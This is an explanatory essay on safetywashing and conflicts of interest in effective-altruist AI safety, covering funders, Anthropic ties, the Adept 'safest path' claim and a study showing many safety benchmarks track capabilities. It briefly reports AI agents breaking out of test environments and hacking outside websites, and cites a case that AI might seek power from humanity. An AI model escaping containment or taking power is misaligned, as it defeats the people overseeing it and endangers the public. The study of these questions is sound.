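# Safetywashing and Conflicts of Interest in Effective Altruist AI Safety

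## The movement, the funders and the companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It began among donors who wanted to know which global poverty charities worked. Over the past decade, a large part of the movement has turned to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People from the movement have funded AI safety research, staffed AI safety organisations and joined the companies that build advanced AI.

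Critics accuse some of these people and companies of safetywashing, which means presenting work as making AI safer when it does little or nothing for safety. They also suspect that money, friendship and loyalty bias what people in this circle say, or even what they notice. Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Some think the circle is too lenient with AI companies, above all Anthropic. Others, including officials in the Trump administration, think it exaggerates the danger of AI.

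### From malaria nets to AI

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the movement's starting argument in 1972. He reasoned that if a passer-by ought to ruin good clothes to save a drowning child, people in rich countries ought to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer, which The Standard of Hong Kong carried in October 2026, traces what followed. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do rather than by overheads and executive pay, as earlier ratings had. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

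A typical EA comparison, from *Effective altruism in depth* on the movement's website, is that insecticide-treated nets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. People in EA drew on comparisons like this to develop a general test for choosing problems, which favors those that are large, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that extra effort would make progress.

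Part of the movement came to AI by applying the same test. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced in 2016 that the grantmaker he then led would make AI risk a major priority that year, and he cited exactly those criteria. The careers charity 80,000 Hours went further in 2025, when it turned its proactive work towards AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks; it explained the decision in 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The case that 80,000 Hours now makes runs roughly as follows:

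- By 2040, and possibly much sooner, AI systems will probably be able to do the most economically valuable kinds of mental work.
- Such systems could make coups easier to stage and very powerful weapons easier to design, or could have goals of their own and try to take power from humanity.
- The result could be extinction, or a future that people no longer shape.
- Only a few thousand people work on the problem.
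- Laws and norms for AI are still forming, so those few people can influence them.

A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Someone who expects slow progress rejects the opening claim, and someone who thinks engineers will fix faults as they appear, as they do with other machines, rejects the step from capable systems to catastrophe.

The movement calls such a catastrophe an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines the term as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically cut down its potential. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people went on living under it.

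Some people put AI first because they are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority because far more people may live then than have lived so far. But the argument can also work without counting future people. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that all of them die by one in a million saves roughly 8,000 lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). At $5,500 a life, saving as many people with malaria nets would cost $44 million. A donor who believes that spending $44 million on AI safety would reduce the risk by more than one in a million should therefore prefer AI safety.

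Nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure, and 80,000 Hours says that it does not take such calculations literally. Researchers can test nets in controlled trials, but there is no equivalent for catastrophes, as the movement concedes about pandemics and nuclear war on its website, in *Frequent questions & honest objections*. So a donor to a malaria charity can find out whether the nets arrived and whether deaths fell, while a donor to AI safety has to rely much more on the judgment of people in the field, many of whom have a job, a grant or a friend at stake.

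Not everyone in EA has made this turn. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which rests on roughly 1,850 responses, AI risk tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. About 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. They would give 29.6% to causes that help people alive now, against 45.8% among the less engaged. The highly engaged lean towards AI, but these figures do not show whether involvement changes people's minds or whether people already worried about AI get more involved.

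### Who is who

The biggest funder of effective altruist AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and donor adviser that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so in practice the couple supply most of the money and Coefficient Giving researches and advises on where it should go. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving opened its programmes to other donors, whose share of the funding has been growing (Coefficient Giving 2025).

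Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a short time another very rich patron of the movement. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. FTX collapsed in 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. He too was an early investor in Anthropic.

Two organisations do much to hold the movement together. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, supports hundreds of local groups, makes grants through EA Funds and publishes effectivealtruism.org, the source of the movement's self-descriptions above. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, offers career advice, a podcast and a job board. It considers itself part of the EA ecosystem but addresses a much wider audience. Neither can give the movement orders. EA has no membership or governing body, and *Frequent questions & honest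 objections* stresses that it has "no central authority or leadership", which is accurate as far as formal power goes. But one funder and a few organisations pay for or run many of the places where people in the movement meet, look for work and argue.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier AI company, one of the few that train the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2015, and Musk wanted it to guard against dangerous AI. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and can appoint its board, according to Olson (2026), *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.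 Both companies employ safety researchers while selling the technology they worry about.

METR is a nonprofit outside evaluator that tests AI models, mainly to see how much they can do without human help. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is one of the oldest AI safety groups. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and MIRI now wants governments to halt the race towards it. Yudkowsky's writing gave rise to the rationalist community, an online community devoted to clear reasoning that shares many members and ideas with EA.

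Much of the argument about these organizations takes place on two websites. The EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism builds and moderates, is the movement's main discussion board, and LessWrong is the rationalists'. Grantmakers, company employees and anonymous critics post on both. The posts are not peer reviewed, so a claim's reliability depends on its author's evidence and how well it holds up against objections in the comments.

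### Mainstream and outside

The "mainstream" of EA's AI safety work means Coefficient Giving, central organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and the people they employ. The term refers to their closeness to the money and the institutions, not to what most people in EA believe. An employee of one of these bodies may privately disagree with all of them.

Anthropic does not fit neatly on either side of this line. It is a commercial company, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from EA, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.) But people move between the two sides. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from the grantmaker to a job helping to design Claude's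 character. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic too. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story.

The critics outside this mainstream have little in common. MIRI and other rationalist critics share its fear of extinction but think it is far too comfortable with the companies building the technology it fears. Campaigners for a pause in AI development make a similar criticism more angrily. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her organisation money because it serves Anthropic's interests. Anyone can check whether a grantmaker funded a group, but its reasons for refusing are much harder to establish. A funder might turn down a protest group because it doubts that protest works.

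AI ethics scholars, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, study harms that AI already does through discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction that benefits the companies. EA's political opponents, by contrast, want less alarm and less regulation, and they often attack the movement's moral outlook more than its finances. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei called an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Such comparisons offend many people, though health economists routinely make them when deciding how to spend limited budgets, and the remark has no bearing on whether money influences anyone's judgment.

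### What a conflict of interest is

Medicine has dealt with conflicts of interest for longer than AI safety has. A standard definition comes from the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, part of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine. Under this definition, professionals have a conflict of interest when their situation creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their judgment or actions regarding a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or honest research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, family, students or colleagues. Most of these are respectable, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

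Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it has influenced anybody. A teacher who has to mark her own son's exam has a conflict before she reads a word of it. She may mark him fairly, be generous without noticing, or mark him down because she is anxious not to seem generous. Pointing out the conflict doesn't accuse her of anything, and it doesn't show whether the mark is wrong or in which direction. To learn that, the school would need a colleague to mark the same paper without seeing the name.

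People with conflicts of interest often reply that others should judge only their work. The Institute of Medicine's committee answered that those who depend on a professional's decision often cannot judge it, or can do so only after the damage is done. It added that even a sound decision may fail to win trust if the person who made it stood to gain. Both answers apply easily to AI, where few outsiders can check a company's claim that its model is safe. They are reasons to disclose and manage conflicts, but not to assume that a conflicted person is wrong.

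Medical conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and the committee did not claim that money corrupts more than friendship does. In a small community where colleagues are also housemates, spouses and former employees of one another's funders, a register of shareholdings would leave out many relevant relationships. The committee's list of secondary interests does not include strong belief, so a researcher who sincerely thinks that AI will kill everyone, or that Anthropic is humanity's best hope, may be badly mistaken without having any conflict of interest. The medical definition also applies to the critics, since a campaign group that raises donations on the strength of its warnings has a secondary interest in them, just as an Anthropic shareholder has one in reassuring the public.

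The dispute over EA and AI safety comes down to three questions, each needing its own evidence. The first is what counts as safetywashing and how anyone could test for it. The second is whether the ties between funders, companies and researchers distort judgment, and if so, whether towards complacency or alarm. The third is what would help, since disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

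## What safetywashing means

Environmentalists use the word "greenwashing" for companies that make themselves or their products look better for the environment than they are. Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong on 1 July 2022. His opening example was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and, by his account, spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. (He admitted in a footnote that the figures came from a book critical of Chevron and might mislead.) Scholl thought that as AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, attracted money, attention and recruits, people had more reason to make their projects look friendlier to alignment than they were.

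### Where the word comes from

The standard example of greenwashing is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment, which also saves the hotel money on laundry. Scholl guessed that such notices do a little good on balance, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. He also suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities cost them less. Greenwashing can therefore mislead people even when it does some good and some of those involved are sincere.

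"Ethics washing" came before safetywashing. In the late 2010s, after scandals over disinformation, harvested personal data and biased algorithms, technology companies published ethical principles and appointed advisory boards. Ben Green, who edited the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, which found two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. His own article in the issue, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), defines ethics washing as the use of ethical language to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compares 21 sets of guidelines, had already argued that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves and that no specific laws are needed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic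 decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner's warning that companies were treating ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option.

These scholars had some evidence of motive. Green cites an ethnographer who routinely heard people at Silicon Valley ethics events describe ethics as a way to hold off government regulation. He also cites two insiders. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, concluded that the industry used ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote that talk of "ethical AI" fitted a Silicon Valley effort to escape legally enforceable limits. Both men had become critics of the projects they described, and neither could speak for every company. But they had seen the work from inside, and most people who accuse AI companies of safetywashing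 have not.

The word "safetywashing" may have started among people working in AI ethics. A commenter under Scholl's post recalled hearing it a lot while working in that field in 2018. Scholl replied that he had found little when he searched LessWrong and Google before writing, and the commenter thought most of the conversations had been on Twitter and perhaps Slack. The commenter gave no example from the time, so the earlier date depends on one person's memory.

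Later definitions differ on which claims count as safetywashing. *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the EA Forum on 13 January 2023, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority, when that is untrue. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes overstating one's commitment to safety, as when an organisation advertises its dedication while very few of its researchers do work that improves safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Hendrycks, applies the word to presenting a technique as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other abilities. The paper uses benchmark scores to look for such cases.

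A company could be safetywashing under one of these definitions but not under another. A company with two excellent safety researchers and a large advertising budget overstates its commitment to safety, even though its research is sound. Another might honestly report that it has two hundred safety researchers but still be passing off ordinary product improvement as safety work.

### How an empty claim pays

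Safetywashing works when an audience values safety but cannot check for it. Job applicants and donors can read a company's website, but they can rarely find out how much power its safety team has. *Beware safety-washing* lists some easy things a company can do to look safe. It can choose whichever approach to safety suits its business, or feature its safety team in the press without letting the team decide much.

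Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million a year to a company because it attracts staff, investors and goodwill, while a serious safety programme costs $8 million and a persuasive brochure costs $500,000. If outsiders could tell the two apart, the company with the programme would gain $2 million and the company with the brochure would lose its $500,000. Since they cannot, both companies earn the full $10 million, and the company with the brochure gains $9.5 million while the one with the programme gains only $2 million.

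Eventually outsiders notice that about half of such claims are empty, and they give all of them half as much credit. The reputation is now worth $5 million to anyone who claims it. The brochure still makes $4.5 million, but the serious programme loses $3 million a year. The honest company loses money because other companies exaggerate, which gives it a financial reason to cut its programme.

The arithmetic leaves out any benefit that a company gets from safety itself. A company that fears its own models has reason to pay for precautions even if they earn it no public credit. *Beware safety-washing* acknowledges this in a footnote, but adds that safety can seem a waste of resources to a company that thinks the fears are exaggerated or considers only the short term. The figures also assume that outsiders can't check a company's safety claims, but an honest company can recover the value of its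 reputation by letting someone credible check them.

The evidence that empty claims help companies is better for food than for AI. *Beware safety-washing* quotes a Vox article about a national survey by C.O.nxt, a food marketing firm, in which over half of consumers said animal welfare and "natural" claims on packages made them more inclined to buy. But the survey measured only what shoppers said they would do, and some of the labels were true. Nobody has run an equivalent survey of engineers choosing between AI companies, though it would not be hard.

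The EA Forum account describes harms beyond lost money. People may work for or fund a company because they misunderstand what it does. Others may worry less because competent people seem to be handling the problem. The word "safety" also becomes less useful, even to people who use it accurately.

### The "safest path to general intelligence"

Scholl gave one example from AI. A newly launched company aimed to train transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. (An API lets one program operate another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

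Scholl did not name the company, but the details match Adept, a San Francisco start-up whose chief executive, David Luan, announced it on 26 April 2022. *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022), a blog post from the following day, reproduces the relevant part of the announcement. Adept gave three reasons for its claim. Its models were much narrower than giant models that write text or make decisions on their own. Because they only connected a user to existing software, bias would be easier to reduce. And the product would let the company learn people's preferences and build in human feedback at every step.

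None of these reasons does much to support the conclusion. People who fear general intelligence worry about a very capable system that pursues the wrong goals or serves the wrong people, and less bias would not help much with that. The claim to be narrow fits badly with Adept's launch press release, which announced a model that would use "every software tool and API that people use today". In the same release, Luan argued that true general intelligence requires transformers that can act as well as read and write, and he was offering to add the ability to act, which existing models lacked. Human feedback sounds more relevant, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users tend to prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them also makes it more capable.

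Adept could have made the better argument that an assistant working beside a person, one step at a time, is easier to supervise than one acting alone, and that the world might have been safer if such products had beaten the alternatives. But to support "safest", Adept would have had to compare its design with others on the risk of losing control.

Adept's press release announced $65 million from investors and called the product a "practical path to general intelligence", without the word "safest". In it, a partner at Greylock, one of the lead investors, praised Adept for "pushing the frontier of generally capable models". An editor may simply have trimmed a sentence, but the financial press read about progress at the frontier, while readers of the company's blog also read about safety.

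Scholl had spoken to nobody at the company and relied only on its website. He guessed that the project hurt the chances of safe AGI more than it helped, but thought he might be missing something. His guess was never tested, as Amazon later hired Luan and four of his co-founders, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. Adept gave up general AI because of the attention and fundraising it demanded, as Neowin reported in *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept*.

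### Does it have to be deliberate?

Nothing public shows whether Luan believed what he wrote. People who use the word "safetywashing" disagree about whether that makes any difference.

Some people reserve the term for deliberate deception, and many of those accused of safetywashing hear it that way. Others, including some regular writers on LessWrong, also apply it to sincere researchers inside AI companies. In their usage, a researcher can believe everything in a paper and still be safetywashing, because the employer's money and reputation have skewed the work and its mistakes keep favouring the employer. Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens, and only corporate public relations looks much like a plan to mislead. In the other two, papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers are labelled safety research by default, and applicants describe ordinary research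 as safety research to please grantmakers. *Beware safety-washing* mentions a Forbes article that sorts ethics washers into four groups: those who act in ignorance, those who let good intentions slip, those who stretch the truth, and those who lie outright.

Under the narrow meaning, an accuser has to show what somebody knew. A leaked memo might prove this, but misleading statements alone usually will not. Few accusations would succeed, and the ones that did would justify dismissals or lawsuits. A company that believed its own marketing would be innocent of safetywashing, however many recruits it misled.

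The broad meaning lets outsiders argue from published work without judging anyone's state of mind, but it makes blame harder to assign. Some people who use the term this way still hold the researcher responsible, and compare the case to a scientist who has convinced himself that it is fine for his studies to help a tobacco company look responsible. Others think that blame only makes people defensive. If a passenger on a crowded train has crushed a stranger's lunch without noticing, telling him about the lunch will do more than telling him that he has behaved badly. Both sides could agree that carelessness is wrong. A research manager who never asks whether the team's work reduces any danger has done something wrong, even if everything the team publishes is sincere.

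The wide meaning also makes accusations harder to prove. To show that an employer's interests have skewed a researcher's work, an accuser would have to show that the researcher's errors favour the company more often than those of comparable people elsewhere, and even people who use the word in this sense admit that this is difficult to judge. Accusers can also be unfair, perhaps unintentionally, by proving that work was skewed and then condemning its author as a liar. Accusers can avoid most of these problems by saying which meaning they intend.

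Critics can question a company's incentives without doubting its sincerity. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware, for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that he thinks many of the views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks American AI companies face a commercial threat from cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, which gives the American companies a second reason to want safety rules.

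### Objections to the word

A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* argued that safetywashing is harder to identify than greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or at how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is unclear how an outsider can say that a company is doing it wrong. Someone replied that people know less about the right approach to the climate or to humane food than the comment implied. That is true, but it hardly solves the problem, because emissions can at least be measured.

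People can judge many safety claims by the standards those claims set, without first agreeing on a theory of AI safety. A company that promises to run certain tests before a release has either run them or not, whatever anyone thinks of the tests. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and perhaps California law, when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

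Companies can weaken this kind of standard, however, because they write the promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026 its evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments and were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Companies can also weaken outside standards, though with more difficulty. Another commenter on the EA Forum post, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, wrote that the involvement of major companies seemed to have weakened existing standards and increased the number of lax certification schemes. The commenter called this only weak evidence about AI.

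The person who raised the yardstick problem feared that "safety-washing" would become a way to attack anyone with a different view of safety. The fear is reasonable, because people already make the charge for opposite reasons. The EA Forum list of tactics includes using "safety" to mean AI that is unbiased and not hateful. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes nearly the opposite criticism. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she faults Anthropic for a "veneer of safety" and for attending too much to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot can do today. If both criticisms counted as proof of safetywashing, every company that worked on any kind of safety would be guilty of it.

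Much of this quarrel would go away if people said which danger they meant. *Beware safety-washing* recommends the term "existential safety" for work on threats to humanity's survival, and the commenter liked the idea. People would still disagree about priorities, but that isn't dishonest. In a similar debate about ethics, Elettra Bietti's article in *Technology Ethics in Action* looks for a middle ground between ethics washing and "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing all talk of ethics as a front.

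Other sceptics doubt that the problem is large, at least for research on existential risk. Such research is expensive and strikes most people as strange, so a company could gain more goodwill by making promises about privacy or hate speech. On this view, people who work on everyday AI harms have more to fear from safetywashing. But a company can benefit from impressing only the small community around LessWrong and EA, which includes machine learning engineers whom the companies want to hire and others with influence over money and policy.

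Talk of catastrophe has also become less strange, and it takes far fewer resources than research. By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own technology in essays and at the United Nations while their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's reply is the stronger one, because a pause requires a sacrifice from the company that a speech does not.

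### A test for a suspect claim

Four questions separate a charge of safetywashing from a general dislike of the company.

1. What exactly did the company or researcher claim? "We care about safety" is too vague to test, while "our product is the safest route" and "we will run these tests first" are not.
2. To whom did they claim it? A phrase that specialists read correctly may mislead a parent or a job applicant.
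3. What evidence would show the claim to be false, and can anyone outside get it?
4. Who gains if people believe it?

The answer to the third question decides the matter. The fourth only helps an investigator judge how hard to look, because a profitable claim can also be true. A hotel that cuts its laundry bill, for example, may really be saving water. The same questions apply to accusers, who should say what evidence would clear the accused.

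Adept is a clear case of safetywashing in the wide sense. Its launch announcement, whose readers included possible customers and recruits, claimed that its product was the safest path to general intelligence. Evidence that an AI able to operate any software is no easier to control than other designs would count against this claim. Adept's own reasons did not address that point, and later events have not supported the claim. The Associated Press reports that agents from leading AI companies have since broken out of their test environments and hacked outside websites. Because these were other companies' agents, the incidents count against the general idea that AI is safer when it acts through software tools, not against Adept's unfinished product. Adept stood to gain staff, customers and a good reputation. Its claim went far beyond the support it offered, and its main work was making AI more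 capable. None of this shows that Luan was lying, so the charge of safetywashing in the narrow sense is unproven.

One doubtful case is a lawsuit that, according to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, eight American state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly deceiving consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. The audience was the general public, including parents, who could not examine the product as an engineer might. OpenAI gains when families trust ChatGPT, and attorneys general, most of whom are elected, gain from taking on a large technology company. Deciding whether this was safetywashing would require evidence of what OpenAI knew about the risks to children when it made each statement, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Neely, a former lawyer, points out that the states' case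 rests on what OpenAI said about the model, not on the model being dangerous. OpenAI could therefore lose if it overstated the safety of a fairly safe product, or win if it described the risks honestly, even if some children were harmed.

The example of a false accusation comes from the commenter who worried about bludgeons. The commenter imagined a researcher who has studied the arguments for existential risk and finds them flimsy, but who expects AI to do serious damage through faulty medical diagnoses or weapons that misbehave, and leads a team that tries to prevent it. The commenter shares these views and knew a significant number of others who did, some perhaps secretly. If the researcher says "I work on AI safety", a reader of the EA Forum might call it safetywashing. But the researcher is claiming that the team makes existing systems safer, which anyone with access to the systems could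 disprove by finding that they fail as often as before. The researcher earns a salary and the employer gets some credit, but that is no objection if the failures do become rarer. The accuser may be right that the researcher has chosen the wrong problem, but would have to argue that on its merits. The accusation would become fair only if the employer cited the team's work as proof that it had the risk of extinction under control.

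## Testing whether safety research measures safety

Arguments about whether a particular claim is safetywashing often stall because nobody has a number to argue about. Ren and colleagues tried to supply one in 2024. AI companies and researchers report much of their progress through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. If larger and better-trained models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its safety score by building the models it would have built anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore measured how closely scores on each of a range of popular safety benchmarks followed the models' general ability.

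### How the measurement works

The researchers tested 26 chat models, tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and separately tested 27 base models without that tuning. The chat models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to Meta's Llama-3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Every model took twelve ordinary capabilities tests, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions, common-sense puzzles and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

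Each model now had twelve scores, which had to be combined into one. Ren and colleagues first rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted mix of the twelve tests on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its total on that mix. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and the tiny Qwen scored −7.56.

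A plain average of the test results would have been simpler than the technique used to produce the single score. Co-author adamk defended the choice in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong summary (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), explaining that the technique gives more weight to tests that separate strong models from weak ones. He suspected that an average would lead to much the same results. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so it is a fair summary but leaves out more than a fifth of the differences.

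In the last step, Ren and colleagues compared rankings. For each safety benchmark, they reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. They did the same with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

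Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose five models have the following ranks, with 1 the best:

| Model | Capabilities | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's capabilities rank and its safety rank. On test A, only Q and R change rank, by one place each, so the squares add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test B, the squares are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

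The models' ranking on test A almost matches their capabilities ranking, so a company could score well on it without doing anything for safety except building a better model. On test B, more capable models did slightly worse overall, so a company couldn't expect to rise in the ranking just by making its model more capable. But there are only five models. If their ranks on test B were shuffled at random, the correlation with capabilities would be −0.3 or lower about one time in three, and 0.9 or higher about one time in 24.

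Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. Their twelve capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called any correlation under 40% low.

### What Ren and colleagues found

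Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. The table gives their main figures for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Supervising very capable AI | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
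| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Static robustness (fixed trick questions) | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written attacks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| | Attacks written by another AI (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
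| Harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lack of weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| | WMDP, cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |

The minus signs at the bottom of the table mean that more capable models scored worse on those measures. They contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and they were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer.

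Two benchmarks with the same label can relate differently to capabilities. More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises what people consider right and wrong, but they do not behave better in MACHIAVELLI's games. Ren and colleagues suggested that scores rise with capabilities on tests of moral knowledge but may not on tests of behaviour, and they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. Robustness benchmarks showed a similar split. More capable models did better on fixed sets of trick questions but were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

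Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and its correlation with accuracy depended on the metric. Among language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and RMS calibration error at only 20.1%. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 80% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but the first gets the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.24, where lower is better) because the Brier score also penalizes a model for being uncertain or wrong. RMS calibration error measures only miscalibration, so the second model scores better on it.

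The study comes closest to documenting a case of safetywashing in its discussion of BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, and a fair model should answer that it cannot tell. The other half, included for comparison, supply the missing facts. Scores on this second half have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting them as a safety result anyway. They offered no evidence that anyone at the company meant to mislead, so the charge holds at most in the wide sense of safetywashing, which doesn't require intent.

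### Who did the study

Nine of the twelve authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that the senior author, Dan Hendrycks, directs. The others were at UC Berkeley, Stanford and Keio University. The authors thanked a colleague at the Center for help with computing resources and named no outside funder. Hendrycks had earlier held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he disclosed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022).

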